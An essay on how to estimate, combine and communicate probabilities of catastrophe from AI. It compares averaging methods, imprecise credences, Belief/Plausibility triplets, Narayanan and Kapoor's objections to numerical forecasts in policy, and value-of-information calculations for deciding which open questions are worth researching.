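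The economist replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts. One advocate of the method cites two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the mean or the median. The method also treats 99% and 99.99% as very different opinions, while the ordinary mean barely distinguishes them. But the same advocate recommends the ordinary mean for combining models that can't all be true, and A's three possibilities are mutually exclusive, since alignment can't be both easy and hard.

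The economist eventually called the preference for the geometric mean weak and said that any single average hides what matters. This is a large concession because the ordinary mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, a modest change from 15%, whereas the geometric mean of 1.6% had looked like a reason for the Future Fund to rethink its priorities.

The comparison with aliens fails at the same point. For the galaxy to be empty, life has to be absent around 100 billion stars, and the chance of that depends on the whole distribution. Human extinction is one event, and its probability is the mean. As with Pearl's suspect coin, the spread would matter if the same unknown risk applied repeatedly. Suppose ten AI projects each carried A's risk, which was 1% for all ten, 10% for all ten or 64% for all ten. A and B would both put the chance of getting through a single project at 90%. A would put the chance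 of getting through all ten at 65%, while B, who is sure that each project carries a 10% risk, would put it at 35%.

### Whose uncertainty the simulation measures

Another objection is that the survey measured differences between people rather than each person's uncertainty. Respondents gave single numbers, though some said they would have preferred to give a distribution. Two respondents might have said 50% for the same step, one because it seemed like a coin toss and the other because they were torn between 1% and 99%. The simulation treats these answers the same. So although half of the imaginary forecasters have a risk below 3%, it doesn't follow that anyone believes there is a 50% chance that we live in a world with a risk that low.

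The economist agreed that the weakest part of the argument was treating a survey of people interested in AI risk as a distribution for the risk itself. The result also depended on a few unusual answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question (about four people at each end), as a reader suggested, raised the best estimate from 1.6% to around 7%.

Mixing people's answers at random causes a further problem, because someone who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the others. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. The optimist's total is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so someone who thinks each of them is equally likely to be right should say 47%. But if a computer picks each answer from one of them at random, it will pick all six of the pessimist's only about once in 64 tries, and the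 average total is 2.6%. Even the ordinary mean is far too low here, because the simulation picks each answer independently, although the pessimist is more likely to be right about the second step if they are right about the first.

This happened to some extent in the real survey, as the economist's own figures show:

| What was done with the same survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
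| Multiply each person's answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Mix people's answers, multiply, then take the mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Some people skipped questions, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The economist found few strong correlations between the answers, and thought that an error of about half wasn't a disaster when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. That is reasonable, but the average respondent's own six answers imply a risk of 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%, so the survey gives no reason to think that the Fund was overestimating the risk. Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, and the rest comes from mixing different respondents' answers.

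Sandberg and colleagues also treat their factors as independent. They tested two possible links between the factors, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found that the effect was modest. Opinions about AI are probably more closely related to each other than the rate of star formation is to the origin of life.

### When a thin tail dominates

The mean can still give strange results. The forum post gets its title from an example in which a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that the universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea but, when pressed for numbers, gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist correctly calculates the mean and reports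 that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of doom.

About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the top slice. The post then offers the cosmologist a device that would remove the danger forever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the mean, he should use it. The post calls this crazy and objects that the mean favours dangers nobody can disprove. Astronomers have good evidence that the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid this century is around one in a million, while the cosmologist's total ignorance makes a simulation shutdown look thousands of times as dangerous.

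A reader replied that the distribution is at fault, not the averaging, and this seems right. The cosmologist arbitrarily chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as the lowest possible risk. The same method would have given 1 in 23 if he had chosen 10⁻¹⁰, and 1 in 2,300 if he had chosen 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An expression of pure ignorance shouldn't depend so heavily on that choice. And if he would refuse to use the device, he presumably doesn't believe there is a 1% chance that the risk is above 10%.

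This is a good reason to publish the mixture as well as the mean. If the cosmologist cut the weight on the top slice from 1% to 0.1%, the mean would fall to about 1 in 1,200, and he should leave the device alone. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% credence from a 0.1% credence in something so strange. Readers can't tell from "1 in 230" alone that the figure depends on that distinction. With the distribution, they can find the slice responsible and ask what supports it.

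### Naming the question behind the spread

A distribution without labels is much less useful, because a forecaster can split any probability in many ways. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. They could correctly describe this as an equal chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, an equal chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk, depending on which facts about the draw they treat as settled first.

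B could therefore produce a spread as wide as A's, for instance by estimating the risk both with and without terrorists getting hold of a powerful AI system. If A and B each published a curve without saying which uncertainty it showed, readers might conclude that the same research would change both their minds.

The label also shows what a policy could change. Three-quarters of the experts in a survey might say that aligning a powerful AI system is hopeless. They could mean that the technical problem has no solution, or that careless companies will be able to build such systems and won't bother to solve it. If they mean that the problem has no solution, a law might reduce the risk in the bad case but can't make that case less likely. If they mean that companies will be careless, a law that kept those companies out could change the three-quarters figure itself.

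## Ranges, degrees of evidence and declining to give a number

Suppose forecaster C accepts A's three conditional estimates but doubts that anyone has enough evidence to support weights like A's, and so assigns none. C can report only that the risk is between 1% and 64%. A could report the same range, but can also use the weights to average the three estimates to 10%.

Some philosophers think C is right to stop there. Some risk analysts think C should add a measure of how strong the evidence is, and some critics of AI forecasting think C should keep numbers out of policy debates.

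### Imprecise credences

Philosophers call C's attitude an *imprecise credence* and represent it with a set of probabilities instead of one. C's evidence is compatible with every probability in the set, and C puts no weights on them, not even equal ones. (Equal weights on 1%, 10% and 64% would be a mixture, with an average of 25%.)

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example of evidence that seems to call for an imprecise credence. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, looks arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't point to any particular number. Lack of evidence alone isn't enough to cause this problem. Hardly anyone knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly the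 right credence. Defenders of imprecise credences think that even a much cleverer onlooker with unlimited computing power would have no better basis for choosing an exact number in the toothpaste case.

Elga describes this view in order to reject it. He thinks a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for every claim, and he argues for this with a pair of bets on tomorrow's weather:

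- The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

A woman who cares only about money knows that she will get both offers, one straight after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains. She might do better to take only one, for instance if she is nearly sure it will rain. But she shouldn't turn down both, because she would give up a certain $5.

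If the probability of rain is p, the dry bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the rain bet is worth 25p − 10. The dry bet is worth taking when p is below 60%, and the rain bet when p is above 40%. Every probability satisfies at least one condition, so a person with a single probability will never turn down both bets.

Now suppose the woman has an imprecise credence in rain, from 10% to 80%.

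| Probability of rain | Dry bet | Rain bet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | +$10.00 | +$5 |

The dry bet is a good deal at one end of her range and a bad deal at the other, so it seems she may reasonably accept or decline it. The same is true of the rain bet, but then she may reasonably decline both and lose the $5. C has the same problem, because a range from 1% to 64% also extends below 40% and above 60%.

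Governments and funders can face choices like this. For example, one research programme might do $15 million of good if alignment is hard and waste $10 million if it isn't, while another might do the reverse. A funder with no view about which is more likely could turn down both programmes if it considered them separately, even though funding both would guarantee a gain of $5 million.

The simplest of several solutions Elga considers is to require people to bet as if their credence were the midpoint of their range, which is 45% for the woman. This stops her from turning down both bets, but it also makes a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45 to her. Anyone who thought a credence of exactly 45% was unjustified should think that price is unjustified too.

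Or perhaps each choice narrows her range. If she turns down the dry bet, her credence in rain becomes 60% to 80%, and she then takes the rain bet. Elga objects that someone who decided to wear a poncho would have to become more confident of rain, even though choosing clothes gives no evidence about the weather.

She could also keep her range and plan to take the rain bet if she turns down the dry one. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who also cares only about money. In one situation, Sally is offered the rain bet after turning down the dry one. In another, she is offered only the rain bet. The bet's possible consequences and her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one and leave her free to refuse it in the other.

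Not everyone accepts Elga's argument. Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise credences, agrees that his theory lets a rational person turn down both bets, but he doesn't mind. Elga finds that implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also criticises Elga's argument, and points out that theories with a single probability have serious trouble representing agnosticism.

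The planning answer seems better than Elga allows. Sally knows about both bets from the start, so she can compare whole plans. Turning down both bets is the only plan that does worse than some other plan whatever the weather. Elga has to assume that once she has turned down the dry bet, how she got there can't matter. Some philosophers reject that assumption because people who stick to their plans tend to do better than people who reconsider at every step.

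The dispute matters to people trying to improve the long-term future. Imprecise credences are a premise of one argument that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action over any other. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorses Elga's view and therefore dismisses the argument.

Even if Elga is right, he doesn't provide a way to find the number, and his conclusion allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different probabilities. C also doesn't always need a single number. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. C should buy it at 50 cents and refuse it at $70, because those choices are right at every probability between 1% and 64%. At $8, C can't decide from the range alone.

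### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports likelihood and strength of evidence separately. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. The IPCC chooses a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and doesn't attach probabilities to the levels.

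In 2021, for example, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. On these scales, A and a scientist who had studied alignment for decades could both call a catastrophe "very unlikely", A with low confidence and the scientist with high confidence.

The confidence level is a warning to the reader, but the IPCC has no formula for combining it with the likelihood. A minister who hears "10%, low confidence" still doesn't know whether to treat the risk as 10%, higher or lower.

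### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn wants AI forecasters to quantify the strength of the evidence. He wants policymakers to keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it, each assessed separately.

His die has one visible star, two visible blanks and three hidden sides. *Belief* in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it. One of the six sides shows a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between them represents ignorance about the three hidden sides. If someone looked at those sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

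For AI, Lohn writes the same information as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The method makes most sense when the evidence bears only indirectly on the question. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports an 80% Belief that he did it. The other 20% counts as ignorance rather than as evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man. The triplet for his guilt is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2].

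Lohn thinks this could reveal what people disagree about. He takes the worried group's probability in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise as 25% and the skeptics' as 0.1%, and shows that both are compatible with the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The worried group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

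### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. To combine their views, an analyst multiplies each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. A product counts towards catastrophe if both parts are for catastrophe, or if one is for catastrophe and the other is ignorance. The same rule applies to no catastrophe. If one part is for catastrophe and the other is against it, the product is *conflict*.

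Suppose each expert assigns all the remaining weight to there being no catastrophe, so that the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict between them is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Two popular rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0].

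Lohn also works through two other ways to interpret the experts. In the first, everything beyond the 15% and 20% is ignorance. In the second, both experts are certain about the rest, but the analyst trusts each of them only 30% and moves the other 70% into ignorance.

| What the experts mean | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
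| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

An analyst can learn little from "15%" and "20%" alone, because the combined Belief is 3% or 32% depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

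The 4.2% may look odd because it is lower than either expert's figure. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and found independent evidence that lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. Together they have more evidence against a catastrophe than either has alone. But people who worry about AI don't usually start at 50%. If both experts had started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the theorem would give about 81%. Dempster's rule doesn't use a starting probability, so it gives 4.2% in both cases.

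Both rules also assume the experts have independent evidence, which AI forecasters rarely do, because most of them have read the same arguments. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. For the two 30%-reliable experts, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The Belief of 5.2% is between their own 4.5% and 6%.

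### From a triplet to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance value and calculating C ÷ (C + N). For the die, this gives 1/6 ÷ 3/6 = 1/3, as before.

Lohn uses the same formula to show that [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25%, though they mean very different things to a policymaker. The second conversion is doubtful because the evidence covers only 0.4% of what the forecaster would need to know. The formula assumes that the missing 99.6% would split in the same proportion as that evidence, one part for catastrophe to three against. Lohn adds that ignorance works like a prior of 50%, but splitting the ignorance evenly would give a probability of 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%.

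Increasing C from 0.001 to 0.002 and reducing ignorance by the same amount raises the probability from 25% to 40%. A forecaster who has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], gets a probability of 100%. The two experts who are 15% and 20% certain and ignorant about the rest also get 100%. With no evidence at all, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives no probability because it divides zero by zero.

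The formula works for the die because the visible sides are a fair sample of all six, or at least the person has no reason to think otherwise. The evidence about AI available in 2026 is probably not a fair sample of everything relevant to extinction, so a forecaster who wants both a triplet and a probability should estimate them separately.

A decision-maker who has only the triplet faces a worse version of C's problem. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, the $100 ticket could be worth anything from 10 cents to $99.70. Even this range assumes that Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, an assumption that Lohn, citing Pearl, warns can fail when the evidence conflicts.

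Lohn also admits an important shortcoming, which is that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and he thinks no rule is right for every problem. He also admits that people who estimate Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and have had much less practice at it than at estimating probabilities. But it might be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn mainly wants people to think and communicate better about risk, so he doesn't rest his case on accuracy. Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, agrees that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

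Triplets are probably most useful for reporting that there is little evidence either way. That is worth telling a minister, and a probability alone doesn't convey it. But a triplet, like an unlabelled distribution, doesn't show which open questions it depends on, so a reader can't tell what the forecaster would need to find out.

### The case against numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think that estimates of existential risk from AI are too weak for governments to use in any numerical form. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government has to justify its decisions to the people whose freedom it restricts. If two strangers put an 80% chance on aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as an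 academic activity or to companies using it, and they don't think that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. One is to estimate it from past cases, as a car insurer does. Insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

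A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should happen, and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and estimate when developers will have that much. This requires far shakier assumptions than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether anyone would lose control of the AGI.

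That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guessing. They point to the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants gave reasons for their numbers, but these were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

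### Whether a track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' accuracy on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the flaw affects only the 1% of questions whose true probability is below 1%, and it barely worsens the forecaster's score even on those. Someone comparing their average scores would need about 100 million questions to tell which forecaster was better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

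These numbers make the task look harder than it is, because they apply to two forecasters who answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test consisting only of rare events would be much faster. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, either the forecaster overestimates such risks or something with a probability of about 0.7% has happened by chance. Organisers could run such a test, but it would not show that a forecaster who is good at predicting rare storms and bankruptcies is also good at predicting human extinction, so the objection about past cases remains.

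Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0% also encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Reciprocal scoring could make the problem worse in later tournaments, because forecasters who have to predict each other's answers can start from the published medians from earlier tournaments, and their estimates would then converge even if no one had learned anything new.

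There are also reasons to expect underestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set these reasons aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

### Policies for a range of views

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They are happy for governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

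In the comments, one reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also thought policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high, not just if it is negligible.

This is a strong reply. People buy fire extinguishers even though an extinguisher would be useless in a house that couldn't catch fire. A rule that allows only policies worth having even if the risk is negligible would exclude most insurance, however cheap.

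Another reader's comment supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect one, and a government can compare that with the danger if it acts. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a product people want. So it is unclear what "risk without precautions" would mean for AI.

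The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, describes a range of outcomes for AI progress. A government could test policies against each outcome and keep those that do reasonably well in all of them, without assigning probabilities. It would need probabilities to judge a policy that does well under some outcomes and badly under others.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

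*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control. It objects to putting probabilities on the risk and adds that nobody knows whether some policies would help or hurt. Restricting access to powerful AI might help people contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies. Encouraging open models would spread that power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

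Their answer is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Most of the measures they list would help on any view of AI, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they recommend that governments "cautiously" promote competition and open models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only for someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, and readers can't tell how unlikely it would have to be.

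The same essay treats catastrophic misalignment as an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war. They think research could show whether the assumptions behind AI catastrophe are true, and they want governments to fund it. So they agree with A about the kind of uncertainty involved, though they would reject A's numbers.

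*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the argument to particular dangers. To guard against biological attacks, for instance, it recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attackers use AI. It estimates that restricting access to the most capable models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because open models catch up quickly. This is also a forecast, but people can check it much sooner than a forecast of extinction.

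They haven't withdrawn the 2024 essay. *At a glance*, their list of their most important work, still includes it among the "foundational" essays. They don't dismiss the danger either. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

Narayanan (2026) also qualifies the whole framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, which he thinks is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Within months, people were arguing about whether such self-improvement had begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified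 tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Skeptics complained that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public report, and pointed out that its spending on computing power had grown even faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about existential risk from AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several forecasters revising their timelines in response to evidence. These revisions show that evidence can at least change their minds about timing, but some of them may still have the same view of how dangerous advanced AI will be when it arrives.

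## Which open questions are worth answering

A government can't fund all the research that might change an estimate, so it needs to know which answers would lead it to act differently. If no answer would, A's 10% is as useful to the government as A's full mixture.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard costs 4 units and halves the risk. (These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.) Without the safeguard, a government that trusts either A or B expects to lose 10% of 100, or 10 units. With it, the government pays 4 units and expects to lose another 5, for a total of 9. It should adopt the safeguard whichever forecaster it trusts.

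Now suppose the government can find out how hard alignment is before it decides. The safeguard is worth its price whenever the risk is above 8%, because half of 8% of 100 is 4. By A's estimates, the expected losses are:

| If alignment is... | A's weight | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.6 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| moderate | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
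| hard | 0.1 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| Weighted average | | 10 | 9 | **6.9** |

Learning the answer first cuts the expected loss from 9 units to 6.9. The difference of 2.1 units is the *decision value of information*, the expected gain from learning the answer to an open question before choosing. A government that trusts A should pay up to 2.1 units for the answer, about half the price of the safeguard, but one that trusts B should pay nothing, because B's risk estimate is 10% whatever the answer is.

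The whole value of 2.1 comes from the chance that alignment is easy, which A puts at 0.6. In that case, the government saves 3.5 units by skipping the safeguard. If alignment is moderate or hard, the government does what it would have done anyway. A cheaper study that showed only whether alignment is easy would therefore be worth just as much. One that showed only whether it is hard would be worth 1.8, because the government would skip the safeguard if the answer was no, which would be a mistake if alignment was moderate.

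Studies can reach the wrong answer, which makes them less valuable. A study with an 80% chance of correctly finding whether alignment is easy is worth about 1.1 units, roughly half as much as one that is always right.

The value also depends on what the safeguard costs:

| Cost of safeguard | Worth buying if risk is above | Best choice now | Value of the answer, by A's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
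| 0.4 | 0.8% | adopt | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | adopt | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10% | either | 2.7 |
| 10 | 20% | don't adopt | 2.2 |
| 40 | 80% | don't adopt | 0 |

A's beliefs are the same in every row. The government should buy a very cheap safeguard even if alignment is easy, and shouldn't buy a very expensive one even if alignment is hard. In both cases, learning how hard alignment is could move A's estimate from 10% to 64% without changing the decision. The answer is most valuable when the government would find the choice hardest without it.

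### What this does to the averaging argument

The argument that A and B should accept the same bet doesn't cover a government that can learn the answer before it acts. With L for the loss, the value of learning it is:

value = min over acts of [sum over answers of P(answer) × L(act, answer)] − sum over answers of P(answer) × [min over acts of L(act, answer)]

The first term is the average loss from the act that minimizes that average, so the headline figure is enough to calculate it. The second term is the average loss when the government picks the best act for each answer, so the choice has to come before the averaging. The value of learning the answer is never negative if learning it is free and causes no delay, because the government could always ignore it.

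Defenders of the average can correctly reply that "find out, then choose" is just another act, with an expected loss of 6.9 plus any loss from finding out, so expected utility still settles the choice. But calculating the 6.9 requires A's conditional estimates and weights, which "10%" doesn't include. Forecaster C has no weights and so can't calculate it either.

Ministers who must choose today between two fixed policies need only one probability for each. They need the mixture if they could instead commission research, run a trial or postpone the decision. Most governments have such options on most questions about AI, though not always for long. If waiting for the study would add more than 2.1 units to the expected loss, the government should adopt the safeguard now.

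### Whether the exact figure matters

Some people who work on AI risk think most effort spent refining estimates is wasted. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a LessWrong post, argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe this century is already enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and the other candidates seem less likely. If so, finding out where the risk lies between 1% and 99% would change few priorities. The post also raises the question of whether there is any project that someone should clearly reject at 1–10% but support at 90–99%.

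One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying than to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

If a precaution halves the risk and costs less than 0.5 units, it is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 25%. If it costs more than 12.5 units, it isn't worth taking at either estimate. Between 0.5 and 12.5 units, it is worth taking at 25% but not at 1%, and this range probably includes many of the policies people argue about. A worldwide halt to advanced AI is an obvious candidate for the project that the post asked for. It would be very expensive, so its supporters usually need a high estimate to justify it.

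The claim about priorities also requires the other risks to be below 1%. In Ord's table, unforeseen risks of human origin are at 1 in 30 and the mixed group of other human risks is at 1 in 50, so AI at 1% would rank below both. A commenter on the post made the related point that the risk most likely to cause a catastrophe isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because the choice should depend on how much the work would reduce the risk.

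The post's author agreed with that, and replied that lowering the risk from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. This is wrong for the first case, where the chance of survival rises only from 90% to 99%. But both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable, and the author is right that the starting point doesn't matter.

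Someone who works on prioritisation strongly disagreed with the post. They would rather have "robust broadly credible values" for the risk than billions of dollars to reduce it, because people use such estimates to set budgets and to decide whether a policy helps or harms. Their example was a race to build AGI. With invented numbers, suppose a country sees a 2% chance that a rival will win the race and cause a catastrophe by misusing AGI. Racing would remove that danger but raise the country's own risk of a catastrophic accident by half its current level. Racing then makes everyone safer only if the accident risk starts below 4%. At 1%, racing adds half a percentage point of risk and removes two, but at 10% it adds five.

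This reply depends on the figure being "broadly credible". A figure might stop a race if all the companies and governments involved accepted it, but not if only one analyst believed it, however precise it was. Refining the figure alone wouldn't win that acceptance.

The post's author eventually preferred to say that precision *beyond an order of magnitude* is unimportant. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether people need to know only which side of some threshold the risk is on, its order of magnitude, or something more precise. It cites Carlsmith, whose estimate rose from about 5% to more than 10%, and says it is unclear whether the increase changed any of his recommendations. It would have changed a recommendation about the 4-unit safeguard, which is worth buying above 8%, but not one about a 1-unit safeguard, which is worth buying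 above 2%. The precision needed depends on the policy. Anyone considering a particular policy can calculate its break-even risk and see whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it.

The questions behind an estimate may matter even if the exact figure doesn't. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares humanity to a driver whose brakes have failed on a road towards a cliff. The driver needs to know whether the cliff is a minute or ten days away, but needs only a rough idea of the odds of surviving the fall, enough to see that it's worth avoiding.

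Another comment quotes Karnofsky on how hard alignment is. He thinks that if there were good arguments that it is very hard, funders could spend a huge amount on spreading them and pushing for cooperation. Given good arguments that it isn't, funders could instead help the countries and laboratories most likely to make wise decisions move faster. These strategies are nearly opposite, and a government that knew only that the risk was 10% couldn't choose between them. A more precise estimate, such as 10.3%, wouldn't help.

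### Measuring how much an answer would change a forecast

The decision value of information is hard to use as a general ranking because it changes with every policy and every price. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a measure that leaves decisions out and calls it "value of information", or VOI. Economists usually use that phrase for the decision value, so *information score* is a less confusing name.

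The score is based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster's credence moves from p to q, the divergence is:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence between the forecaster's credence before and after learning an answer is zero if the credence doesn't move, and it grows as the move gets larger. A question's information score is the average divergence over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A question scores well if the forecaster thinks there is a reasonable chance of an answer that would change their estimate a lot.

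For A, the divergence is 0.071 if alignment is easy, zero if it is moderate, and 0.858 if it is hard. Their average, weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, is 0.129.

The score has a useful connection with *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a person is about something:

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. At 10% it is 0.325, which is also the logarithmic score a forecaster expects if they believe 10% and report it, because both average the same penalty. The information score is a forecaster's present entropy minus the entropy they expect to have after learning the answer, so it is how much they can expect their logarithmic score to improve if they learn the answer before forecasting.

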